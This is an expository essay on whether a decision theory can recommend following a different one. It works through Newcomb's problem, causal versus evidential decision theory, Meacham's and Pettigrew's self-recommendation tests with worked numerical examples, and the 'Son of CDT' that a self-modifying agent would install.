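# Whether a decision theory can recommend that an agent follow a different one

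## The designer's choice and the agent's choice

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. *A* decision theory is one of the rival rules for sorting the options in a decision problem into rational and irrational ones. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, treats such a rule as a function that takes a set of options and some of the chooser's attitudes, such as how probable she thinks each state of the world is, and returns the options she may rationally take.

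Most of the literature applies these theories to someone who already faces a set of options. But people also decide how other choosers will choose. A programmer writes the rule by which a trading program buys and sells, parents bring up a child to keep promises, and someone who expects temptation next month tries to train it out of herself now. A designer is anyone in this position, and a decision procedure is the method the agent then uses to choose. Designing is also a decision, so the theories apply to it too, and a theory can favour building an agent that does what the same theory counts as irrational. Philosophers disagree about whether this refutes the theory or is just a surprising fact about certain situations.

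### Newcomb's problem in numbers

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, left the box empty if it expected her to two-box, and then went away. Nozick specified only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor's powers, while *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives it a record of 99% correct predictions.

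| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To compare the rows, decision theorists use expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and dollars can stand in for it here. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes this with a gap in it:

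$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} cr(w : a)\, u(w)$$

Here *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, *u(w)* is the utility of *w*, and *cr(w : a)* is a placeholder for the probability of *w* given act *a*, which rival theories define differently.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills it with the agent's credence (her degree of belief) in *w* conditional on her doing *a*. If she one-boxes, the predictor very probably foresaw it:

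- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an act would bring about. The forecast has already been made and the agent's choice does not affect it, so she uses the same credence *p* that the million is there when evaluating either act. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The lower row is also better by $1,000 in each column of the table, so decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates*.

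Neither calculation contains a mistake, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) show in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. If we relabel the columns "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", two-boxing no longer dominates, because it pays less than one-boxing when the predictor is right and more when it is wrong. The theories disagree about whether a probabilistic link between act and state matters when the act has no influence on the state. Nozick used an example to suggest that it does not. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not, and the disease is associated with a genetic tendency towards academic life. If Joe chooses athletics, that is evidence that Tom is his father. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to give up an academic career for that reason, since nothing he does now can change who his father is.

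Causal decision theorists think the boxes are like Joe's parentage, but many people disagree. *Newcomb's problem*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one.

### Writing the agent before the prediction

Suppose that the agent is a program, and that the predictor will read its code before filling the opaque box. The program's designer is a convinced causal decision theorist who wants it to win as much money as possible. Should she write a one-boxer or a two-boxer?

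The designer chooses before the forecast, and her choice influences it. If she writes a one-boxer, she causes the predictor to expect one-boxing with probability 0.99, and the program collects $990,000 on average. If she writes a two-boxer, she causes it to expect two-boxing with the same probability, and the program averages $11,000. These averages match the evidential agent's, but here every probability is causal, so CDT accepts them and favours writing the one-boxer by $979,000. Later, the program will take only one of two boxes whose contents it cannot affect, giving up $1,000, which is irrational by CDT's standard for acts.

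*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) includes a diagram of Newcomb's problem that shows why the two verdicts differ. The diagram has nodes for disposition, action and prediction. A disposition is a settled tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as being a one-boxer. Arrows run from disposition to both action and prediction, but none runs from action to prediction. The designer chooses the disposition and so influences both the action and the prediction, whereas the agent at the boxes chooses the action, which cannot influence the prediction.

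Whether a designer should build a one-boxer depends on whether that choice would change the predictor's forecast, and knowing that the predictor is right 99% of the time doesn't settle this. Suppose the predictor relies on the programmer's age and education, which happen to correlate very well with the programs people write. It could be very accurate, but a designer who switched from a two-boxer to a one-boxer would not change its forecast. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) includes this point in a formal model where a policy-maker can spread one decision theory through a population, say by education, and wants the highest average utility. Let Δ be the amount by which installing CDT rather than EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. If the agents' beliefs are accurate and the EDT agents one-box, CDT is the better theory to install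 only if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one.

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, that ratio is 0.001. If a predictor reads the program and is right 99% of the time for both kinds of program, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the predictor is right only 51% of the time, Δ is 0.02, which is still twenty times the threshold. The designer therefore has reason to write a one-boxer even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, provided the prediction depends on what she writes. If it doesn't, Δ is zero and she should write a two-boxer. The same is true if she writes the program after the prediction is made.

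A causal designer departs from CDT only where the departure has good effects, so she does not become a follower of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking does not cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Standard EDT advises against smoking there because smoking would be bad news. Suppose a causal agent is offered two contracts, each of which would irrevocably commit her to a future course of action. One makes her one-box and takes effect before the prediction, and the other makes her refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she would eagerly accept the first and turn down the second, because the second would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without improving her chance of survival.

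The designer's choice and the agent's choice can also differ in problems that don't involve boxes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an extortionist who can read an agent's source code and has a virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would also hurt the extortionist, who therefore releases it only when sure of payment. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying because that is cheaper. Yet CDT also recommends building agents that refuse, because nobody releases the virus against them. The designer picks a policy, which assigns an action to each observation the agent might make, including refusal if the virus appears, while an agent that has already seen the virus picks a single action. The best available policy can include an action that looks like a mistake when the agent carries it out.

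### The puzzle as an argument

Up to this point there is little to argue about. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about Newcomb's problem, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. The quarrel begins when someone uses the designer's verdict against the theory that produced it. That argument has three premises:

1. Choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem, so a decision theory applies to it.
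2. In some cases a decision theory ranks a rival's procedure above its own.
3. A theory that does so cannot be the right theory for the agent.

If CDT is the theory in question, the conclusion is that CDT is false.

Brian Skyrms stated the opening premise in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. If the rules of rational decision are general enough, they cover the choice of decision method, and a rule may then recommend a method that conflicts with it. This is hard to deny for the programmer, who clearly has several programs she could write. It is easier to deny for the agent facing the boxes, because she may never have had a say in how she makes decisions, and in that case there is no choice for a theory to advise her on. This objection narrows the argument but doesn't answer it, because the conclusion still holds for the programmer.

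The Newcomb arithmetic supports the premise that a theory can rank a rival above itself, and CDT is not the only theory in trouble. If both boxes are transparent, Meacham points out, an evidential agent takes both, the predictor foresees this, and she usually leaves with $1,000. EDT therefore ranks a procedure that takes one box no matter what it sees above its own. (How to make this kind of ranking exact is a question in itself.)

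Two replies try to remove the conflict. The first blames the agent's inability to bind herself. A causal agent who could bind herself before the prediction would commit to one-boxing and do as well as any one-boxer, so CDT would give her no reason to prefer a rival theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way in 2004, over a different set of cases. The second reply appeals to how the predictor works. If it forecasts by simulating the agent, then an agent at the boxes cannot be sure that she is not the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice helps determine what goes in the box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether such reasoning could lead CDT to recommend one-boxing, the policy that looks best before the prediction. Both replies have trouble with a predictor that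 made its forecast from the agent's DNA at birth, because she could not have bound herself before then and reading DNA is not obviously a way of simulating her.

Other philosophers accept the argument and give up the theory. David Gauthier wanted agents to choose among whole policies, and functional decision theory (FDT) takes a similar approach. An FDT agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would lead to the best results, counting its effects wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which show the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore compares one-boxing when the opaque box is probably full with two-boxing when it is probably empty, and she one-boxes. This is also the choice her designer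 would want her to make, so she needs no contract to bind her to it.

The remaining premise is that a theory which ranks a rival above itself cannot be right for the agent. Pettigrew gives the most direct argument for it. Suppose a theory is correct, so that it permits exactly the options that are rationally permissible, but it forbids its own use. Then it would be irrational to use a theory that gives only correct verdicts, and Pettigrew thinks this could never be so for an ideal agent. He sets aside theories that are too hard to compute. He mostly tests theories that weigh risk in unusual ways or do without precise probabilities, and in those tests the value of using a theory is exactly the value of the options it selects. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can also gain money because the predictor foresaw which procedure it would use. Causal decision theorists can therefore answer Pettigrew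 that using the correct theory can be a bad idea when somebody is paying people not to use it. They say that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational designer who wants the reward builds an irrational agent. Derek Parfit called a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that people should stop believing it, and he did not think that this alone made a theory false.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor that pays only agents whose rule is to take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Any designer who knew of this predictor would want to build such agents, whatever her own theory, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order makes an act rational. For almost any theory, one can imagine a predictor that fines its followers, so without some restriction the premise would refute nearly every theory, FDT included. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabetical predictor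 is unfair because it pays agents for *how* they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to *what* it expects them to do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasoning. This distinction seems fair, and it narrows the premise to the claim that a theory fails if it recommends a rival in cases where only actual and predicted actions affect the payoff. A causal decision theorist can still reject this narrower premise by arguing that a forecast made yesterday is no more up to the agent than Joe's parentage is up to Joe.

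## What it means for a decision theory to recommend itself

In 1982, Skyrms pointed out that a rule can bear on the choice of decision method. He was considering an agent who will face a sequence of decision problems, which he called a "world", and who chooses one rule to use throughout it. He called this choice the "world decision problem".

Skyrms called a rule self-recommending *for certain worlds*. A rule may recommend itself to an agent who expects only ordinary bets, but recommend a rival if she expects to meet Newcomb's predictor regularly. We therefore can't ask whether CDT recommends itself without saying what the agent expects to face.

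### Meacham's definition

Meacham turned this idea into a definition, using three notions:

- A *decision problem* consists of the agent's current credences, her current utilities and the set of acts open to her.
- A *comprehensive strategy* is a function that maps every decision problem to one of the acts available in it. It is much like a policy, except that it assigns acts to whole decision problems instead of to observations.
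- A *perspective* is a pair made up of a credence function and a utility function. It is the standpoint from which someone evaluates strategies.

Now take any rule X. Let $F_X$ be the set of comprehensive strategies that a follower of X might carry out, which can have several members because X may leave ties. Let $B_X(cr, u)$ be the set of strategies that X ranks best from the perspective of credences *cr* and utilities *u*. To find these, we treat each strategy as if it were a single act and evaluate it in the way X evaluates acts. X is self-recommending from that perspective if

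$$F_X \subseteq B_X(cr, u)$$

In words, whatever a follower of X might do has to be among the things that X ranks best.

By this definition, CDT does not recommend itself from the perspective of the programmer who writes the agent's program before Newcomb's prediction, because every strategy in $F_{CDT}$ takes both boxes and CDT ranks one-boxing strategies higher. CDT does recommend itself from her perspective after the prediction.

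No sensible rule could pass from every perspective, so Meacham excludes three kinds of perspective from which failure wouldn't count against the rule. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. EDT may then rank a strategy of always betting on heads above what a follower of EDT would do, since the follower will be guessing. Because this problem comes from her later credences, Meacham considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization. When such agents learn something, their new credence in any proposition is their old credence in it given what they have learned.

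An agent might care only about the happiness of sentient beings but expect that one day she will care only about money. EDT now favours promoting happiness for life over following EDT, which would soon lead her to collect money at other people's expense. This conflict arises because she expects her utilities to change, so the definition applies only to agents who expect theirs to stay the same.

The last exclusion concerns weakness of will. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she would start drinking if she went. EDT advises her to stay at home, but it ranks the strategy "go and don't drink" above the strategy "stay at home". This is because EDT evaluates a strategy by how good it would be to stick to it, while its advice to stay at home takes into account that she might go and then drink. Excluding such cases requires that the agent give negligible credence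 to departing from the rule.

Outside these cases, a failure is harder to excuse. The agent expects to reason well from her evidence, keep her current desires and follow the rule, yet the rule still ranks another way of choosing above its own. Both standard theories can fail in this way. EDT does so when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Meacham's example for CDT has no predictor.

### Satan's Apple

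The case comes from the 2004 paper in which Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne appealed to binding in defence of standard decision theory. Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and carries on until he has infinitely many pieces. He will offer Eve the first piece in one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he will have offered her all of them two minutes from now. Each piece is worth its size to Eve: 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. Losing her place in the Garden of Eden is worth −10 to her, and she will lose it if and only if she accepts infinitely many pieces.

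Eve follows CDT, and she believes that what she does with one piece has no influence on what she does with the others. Consider her choice about piece number *n*, which is worth $1/2^n$. Perhaps she is going to accept infinitely many of the other pieces. Then she will lose Eden whatever she does with this one, and she may as well eat it. Or perhaps she is going to accept only finitely many of the others. Then one more still leaves a finite number, and she can eat it safely. She gains $1/2^n$ either way, so accepting dominates refusing, just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she accepts them all:

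$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) - 10 = 1 - 10 = -9$$

She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and very nearly 1 if she had taken the first 100 pieces and then stopped, since she would have had almost the whole apple and kept Eden. CDT evaluates these strategies by their effects, and it ranks "take the first 100" about ten units above what a follower of CDT does.

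There is no best strategy, because taking 101 pieces beats taking 100, and taking 102 beats that. Meacham handles this by letting a theory permit any option whose value is within a tiny margin of the least upper bound, which is 1 here. Taking every piece falls far short of that bound, so the theory does not permit it.

It is hard to find a mistake in any of Eve's individual choices. She loses Eden because she accepts infinitely many pieces, and no single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. The trap therefore depends on infinity. If there were only a thousand pieces and Eve lost Eden for eating all of them, a causal agent who had eaten 999 would refuse the last, because she would lose 10 by accepting it. Someone who distrusts infinite sequences of choices could discount the case, but the programmer and the predictor would still pose a problem for CDT. Satan's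 Apple is also a problem for EDT if Eve regards each choice as no evidence about the others.

### Decision theories as options

In Satan's Apple, a theory does badly in one peculiar situation. Pettigrew doubts how much follows from cases like that, because a tool that works badly in one situation may make up for it in others. Judging a theory therefore requires weighing its good results against its bad ones. But weighing outcomes across uncertain situations is what decision theories are for, and using expected utility to do it would beg the question against its rivals. So he uses each theory to weigh its own results.

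Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example in which this makes a difference. A bookmaker offers an agent two bets on a tennis match, one after the other. The first costs £1 and pays £3 if a player named Paolini wins, and the second costs £1 and pays £3 if she loses. Anyone who takes both makes £1 for certain. But an agent who is very averse to risk, and who thinks Paolini has an even chance, declines each bet and misses the certain £1. Many philosophers would call her irrational on that ground alone. Now suppose she thought it just as likely that both bets would be on Paolini winning as that there would be one on each outcome. She can't tell which sequence she is in when she is offered the first bet, so any plan that secures the £1 in one sequence exposes her to a loss in the other. By her own cautious standard, declining every bet is the best plan she could carry out.

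*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) gives the final version of the test. An agent must settle how to choose before she knows which decision problem she will face. She might be leaving instructions for her stockbroker, or appointing someone to act for her. Her options are "picking strategies", each of which selects one option from every problem that might come up. In the 2023 draft, her options were decision theories, but this makes little difference, since a theory matters here only through what it leads her to pick. A state specifies what the world is like and which problem she will face. The utility of a strategy in a state is the utility, in that state, of the option it picks from the problem she faces there.

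We can then apply a decision theory to the choice among strategies. A theory is self-undermining if it forbids every strategy that complies with it. An agent who used such a theory would be unwilling to let anyone who used it choose for her. Pettigrew also defines a weaker failing, in which a theory forbids only some of the strategies that comply with it.

### A case with numbers

*Self-recommending decision theories*, a 2022 blog post by Pettigrew, contains a small example. The agent will face one of two problems, each with probability 1/2. The world is in one of two states, also with probability 1/2 each, and the state is independent of which problem she faces.

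| | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, option A | 3 | 6 |
| First problem, option B | 2 | 8 |
| Second problem, option C | 4 | 19 |
| Second problem, option D | 7 | 9 |

Expected utility theory recommends B in the first problem (5 against 4.5) and C in the second (11.5 against 8). Before she knows which problem she will face, the strategy "B and C" has an expected utility of (5 + 11.5)/2 = 8.25. The other strategies have expected utilities of 8 for "A and C", 6.5 for "B and D" and 6.25 for "A and D". So expected utility theory ranks its own strategy highest.

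This is no accident of the numbers. Write *μ(D)* for the probability of facing problem *D*, *p(w)* for the probability of state *w*, and *s(D)* for the option that strategy *s* picks. Then

$$EU(s) = \sum_{D} \mu(D) \sum_{w} p(w)\, u(s(D), w)$$

The inner sum is the expected utility of the option picked in a particular problem. A follower of expected utility theory maximizes that sum in each problem, so she maximizes the weighted total too. Pettigrew and colleagues prove this for Leonard Savage's version of the theory. They also prove that any strategy does strictly worse if it departs from expected utility in problems with a positive total probability. The result still holds if the problem she faces is itself evidence about the state of the world, as long as she conditionalizes on that evidence.

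Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives a different result. Buchak wanted to allow a rational person to care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. To evaluate an option, we put its possible utilities in order from worst ($u_1$) to best ($u_n$), start with the worst, and add each improvement weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well:

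$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

If *r(x) = x*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r(x) = x²*, the agent is cautious, and a 1/2 chance of an improvement counts for only 1/4 of it. With that function:

- A is worth 3 + ¼ × 3 = 3.75, and B is worth 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.5.
- C is worth 4 + ¼ × 15 = 7.75, and D is worth 7 + ¼ × 2 = 7.5.

So the cautious agent picks A in the first problem and C in the second. Before she knows which one she will face, "A and C" could give her 3, 4, 6 or 19, each with probability 1/4, and "B and D" could give her 2, 7, 8 or 9. The chances of doing at least as well as the second, third and fourth outcomes are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, whose squares are 9/16, 1/4 and 1/16:

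- "A and C" is worth 3 + 9/16 × 1 + ¼ × 2 + 1/16 × 13 = 4.875.
- "B and D" is worth 2 + 9/16 × 5 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 1 = 5.125.

The theory therefore ranks "B and D", which reverses both of its own picks, above "A and C". Picks that rank best separately need not rank best together, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among everything that might happen. When the agent faces the second problem alone, the 19 is the better of two outcomes and has a weight of 1/4. When the two problems are combined, she has only an even chance of facing the second, and the 19 is the best of four outcomes, so its weight falls to 1/16 rather than halving to 1/8.

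### How general the failure is

Buchak's theory is among the theories that permit a pattern of preferences the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, because the two comparisons differ only in the other 89%, which pays £1 million under both options in the first comparison and nothing under both in the second.

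Pettigrew and colleagues show that these preferences cause trouble for a theory that permits them. Suppose an agent must choose between two investments, and there is a 1 in 11 chance that a company will go bust. Safe pays £1 million whatever happens, and Risky pays £5 million if the company survives and nothing if it doesn't. Her theory favours Risky. But suppose she has only an 11% chance of being in a position to invest, and will otherwise get £1 million anyway. If she instructs her stockbroker to choose Safe, she gets £1 million for certain, while instructing him to choose Risky gives her exactly the gamble she turned down in Allais's first comparison. So she would tell the broker to choose Safe, although she would choose Risky herself.

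The problem also arises if her theory favours Safe. In that case, we change what she gets when she can't invest from £1 million to nothing. The two instructions then match Allais's second comparison, and she would tell the broker to choose Risky. If she is indifferent between the investments, a small bonus on one of them breaks the tie and the problem returns. The same construction works for theories that violate the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.

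A defender of Buchak can object that the 11% is rigged and that nobody's real uncertainty looks like this. The objection is partly fair, because people are usually unsure which of many problems they will face, and a theory could fail for one contrived distribution but pass for all the realistic ones. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that a contrived case may still expose an inconsistency, but they also looked at wider distributions. They considered problems with two options and two states, drew the utilities from a range of bell-shaped, flat and skewed distributions, and let *r* be a power function with an exponent between 0.5 and 2. In every case they tried, except ordinary expected utility, the theory ranked some other strategy above its own. They have no general theorem for such distributions, so some risk functions may still pass.

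These failures give a cautious agent reason to appoint somebody slightly bolder than herself but still cautious, rather than somebody who maximizes expected utility. In a calculation from Pettigrew's 2023 draft, an agent with *r(x) = x²* rated any exponent between 1.2 and 2 above her own, but not an exponent of 1, which is expected utility. A risk-seeking agent with an exponent of 0.5 did rate expected utility above her own rule.

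The defender could instead give up conditionalization and let the agent's credences about the company shift when she learns that she can invest, even though this news has no bearing on the company's prospects. Pettigrew and colleagues agree that this would restore harmony but find it hard to accept. The defender could also say that Buchak's theory was never meant to apply to choices between strategies. But for every such choice, there is an ordinary choice between gambles with the same probabilities and payoffs, so she would have to explain why the theory applies only to the choice between gambles.

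### Agents without precise probabilities

Some philosophers think an agent's evidence is often too limited to support a single probability. Suppose an agent knows only that an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Any probability of drawing black between 0 and 2/3 fits what she knows, so on this view we should represent her beliefs by the set of all probability functions that fit. She then needs a decision theory that works with a set of probability functions instead of one.

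One such theory, Γ-Maximin, tells her to choose the option whose *lowest* expected utility across the set is highest. Pettigrew and colleagues test it with two problems, in which we can let pounds stand in for utility:

- In the first problem she can take £10 if the ball is red, or £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise. The lowest expected values are £3.33 and £1, so she bets on red.
- In the second she can take £10 if the ball is *not* red, or £11 if it is *not* black and £1 otherwise. The lowest expected values are £6.67 and £4.33, so she bets against red.

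If she is equally likely to face either problem, her strategy is worth £5 on average, whatever the colour of the ball. Choosing the other option in each problem is worth £6 on average, again whatever the colour. Γ-Maximin therefore forbids the only strategy that follows its recommendations in both problems.

Two more popular theories are less strict. E-Admissibility permits an option if it is best according to at least one probability function in the set. Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative beats it according to every function in the set. Pettigrew's 2023 draft listed both as failing to recommend themselves, along with nearly every other theory for imprecise credences that he considered. He assumed that the agent didn't know which permitted option she would pick, and he averaged over the possibilities. Every function in her set then assigned a higher expected utility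 to choosing one function from the middle of the set and maximising expected utility with it.

The published paper judges the possible ways of picking one at a time, and its verdict is milder. As Pettigrew and colleagues now put it, these theories never straightforwardly undermine themselves. If the agent selects one probability function from her set and maximises expected utility with it in every problem, she complies with both theories, and both permit that strategy. (This assumes that her uncertainty about which problem she will face fits together with her uncertainty about the world in the ordinary way.)

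But E-Admissibility forbids many of the other strategies that comply with it. Suppose the agent's set contains just two probability functions, one that gives some event a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.4. She will be offered either £10 for certain or a bet that pays £20 if it wins, and the bet is equally likely to be on the event or against it. Each function ranks the bet higher in one problem and the £10 higher in the other, so E-Admissibility permits either option in both. Always taking the £10 is worth £10. But on the function that gives the event 0.6, taking the bet only when it is on the event is worth £11, and on the other function, taking it only when it is against the event is worth £11. Neither function ranks always taking the £10 highest, so E-Admissibility forbids that strategy, even though it permits each choice in it.

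Maximality permits this strategy because no single alternative has higher expected utility according to both probability functions. But if the agent has precise probabilities over a wide enough range of problems she might face, Maximality becomes as demanding as the other theory, permitting only strategies that are almost certain to maximise expected utility for one fixed probability function. Under those conditions, neither theory lets her settle each choice by tossing a coin among the permitted options. She has to act as if all her probabilities were precise, and it is not clear what she gains by denying that they are.

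### Passing is cheap

A theory that permits every option in every problem also permits every strategy, including its own, so it passes. Nobody would adopt it. Pettigrew accepts this and uses the test only to eliminate theories. (His argument that failing is fatal is a separate matter.)

Stricter theories can pass for uninteresting reasons too. Maximin ignores probabilities and recommends the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose one of the problems the agent might face offers two options that both pay nothing in some state. Then every theory's worst outcome is nothing, so Maximin ranks all theories equal and permits itself. Yet it also recommends taking £1 for certain over a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p, as *Self-recommending decision theories* points out. Whether a theory passes also depends on what the agent expects. If she is certain which problem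 she will face, each of the theories discussed here ranks its own pick best and passes, including the ones that fail when she is unsure.

### Why the results don't settle Newcomb's problem

The proof that expected utility theory recommends itself uses the same probabilities *p(w)* for every strategy. This is reasonable for the stockbroker, because instructing him to choose Safe neither affects whether the company goes bust nor provides evidence about it. But when the programmer writes her program before Newcomb's predictor reads it, the probability that the opaque box is full depends on which program she writes, so no single *p(w)* applies to every program. Using one would assume that her choice has no influence on the prediction.

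Pettigrew said in 2023 that he was leaving the causal and evidential versions of expected utility theory for future work, and the published paper still does not test them. Pettigrew and colleagues mention a causal decision theorist who would pay for a pill that turns her into a one-boxer before the prediction. They regard this as a different sort of case because the pill gets her a better problem to face later. They suggest that a correct theory should not conflict with itself, at least when the choice of strategy has no causal or evidential bearing on which problems arise or what the options in them are worth. In *Lecture 4* Pettigrew raises the worry that all our theories of rational choice may undermine themselves when acts and states are not independent.

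So these results give no reason to prefer CDT to EDT or the reverse. When states are causally and evidentially independent of acts, both theories agree with Savage's, and all three pass. CDT and EDT disagree only in problems where the proof doesn't apply.

Satan's Apple falls outside the proof for another reason. In the formula, a strategy's value is a weighted average of the values of its individual choices, since the agent will face only one of the problems. Eve faces all of her problems, and whether she stays in Eden depends on her choices taken together. A theory can therefore pass Pettigrew's test for single decisions and still fail Meacham's test for sequences of decisions.

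## What a designer who follows causal decision theory would build

Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT would tell a designer who expects to deal with predictors to build an agent that treats some predictors as FDT does and others as CDT does. This procedure differs from FDT, which looks like the natural candidate because an FDT agent one-boxes without a contract to bind it. Their main example is an agent that can rewrite its own code and is therefore its own designer.

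### Before and after the copying

The agent will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Without communicating, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each cares only about its own payoff. The table gives the agent's payoff first.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Events happen in this order:

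1. At *t* = 1, the agent can modify its own decision procedure.
2. At *t* = 2, somebody copies the agent.
3. At *t* = 3, the agent and the copy can each modify themselves.
4. At *t* = 4, they play.

Suppose the agent follows CDT at *t* = 1. It will be copied later, so both players will use whatever decision procedure it chooses now. If it keeps CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it installs a cooperative procedure, both will cooperate and it will get 2. CDT therefore recommends that the agent replace CDT, because the copy's cooperation would be a causal effect of the modification.

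Now suppose the agent missed that chance and first considers the change at *t* = 3. The copy already exists, and nothing the agent does to its own code will alter the copy's. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates:

- cooperating is worth *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*
- defecting is worth *p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends against the modification. The copy runs the same code on the same information and reaches the same conclusion, so both defect and each get 1.

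The agent has the same preferences and maximises expected utility at both times. But when it imagines acting differently, it holds the copy's behaviour fixed at *t* = 3 and not at *t* = 1. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently, and they say that a CDT agent's target drifts over time. At *t* = 1 the agent can see that the drift will leave it one point worse off, so it has reason to install a procedure that keeps evaluating actions the way the agent does at *t* = 1. Planning to cooperate would not be enough, because an agent that still followed CDT would drop the plan at *t* = 3.

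The copy does not have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think cooperation is still prudent against an opponent that matches the agent's action 90% of the time. If the agent can expect a 90% match when it chooses at *t* = 1, installing cooperation has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while staying a defector has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff whenever the match rate is above 75%. The argument requires that neither player can tell which of them is the original. If they could, an agent that cared only about the original would install "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy" and get 3.

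It also matters who does the modifying at *t* = 3. If an outside programmer can change one player after the copying, Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that she should make it defect. Nobody in the other room is repeating her deliberation, so the other player will do the same thing whatever she chooses. They disagree with CDT only about the agent that modifies itself, because its copy goes through the same deliberation.

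### The successor of CDT

The same reasoning applies to other "Newcomblike" problems, in which somebody predicts the agent or resembles it. Soares and Fallenstein state the general rule. If a causal agent can modify itself at time *T*, CDT tells it to install a procedure that will always do what would have been best according to a causal calculation made at *T*. In Meacham's notation, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

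$$\sum_{w} cr_T(w : \text{install } \pi)\, u(w)$$

Here the credence is the probability, judged at *T*, that *w* would come about if the agent installed π. From then on the agent carries out π and never redoes the calculation from a later standpoint. The procedure it installs is CDT's successor, often called "Son of CDT".

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online encyclopedia entry, illustrates the rule with an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. (Logical decision theory is a family of theories that includes FDT.) A predictor will make its forecast at 9am, using an earlier scan of the agent's brain. If the scan is from 8am, the agent wants its later self to one-box, because the scan will pick up whatever the agent installs at 7am. If the scan is from 6am, the agent wants its later self to two-box. Likewise, it wants to cooperate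 with a clone made after 7am and defect against a clone made before, even though the earlier clone will gain the same power at 7am and make the same change.

The early scan may be just as informative as the late one. A good enough predictor could work out from the 6am scan that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am, and what it will install. Both predictors may therefore expect the same program to face the boxes. The agent distinguishes between them because its choice at 7am affects the 8am scan but not the 6am one.

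| Problem | CDT | Successor of CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan after the installation | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan before the installation | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, copy made after the installation | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, copy made before the installation | defect | defect | cooperate |

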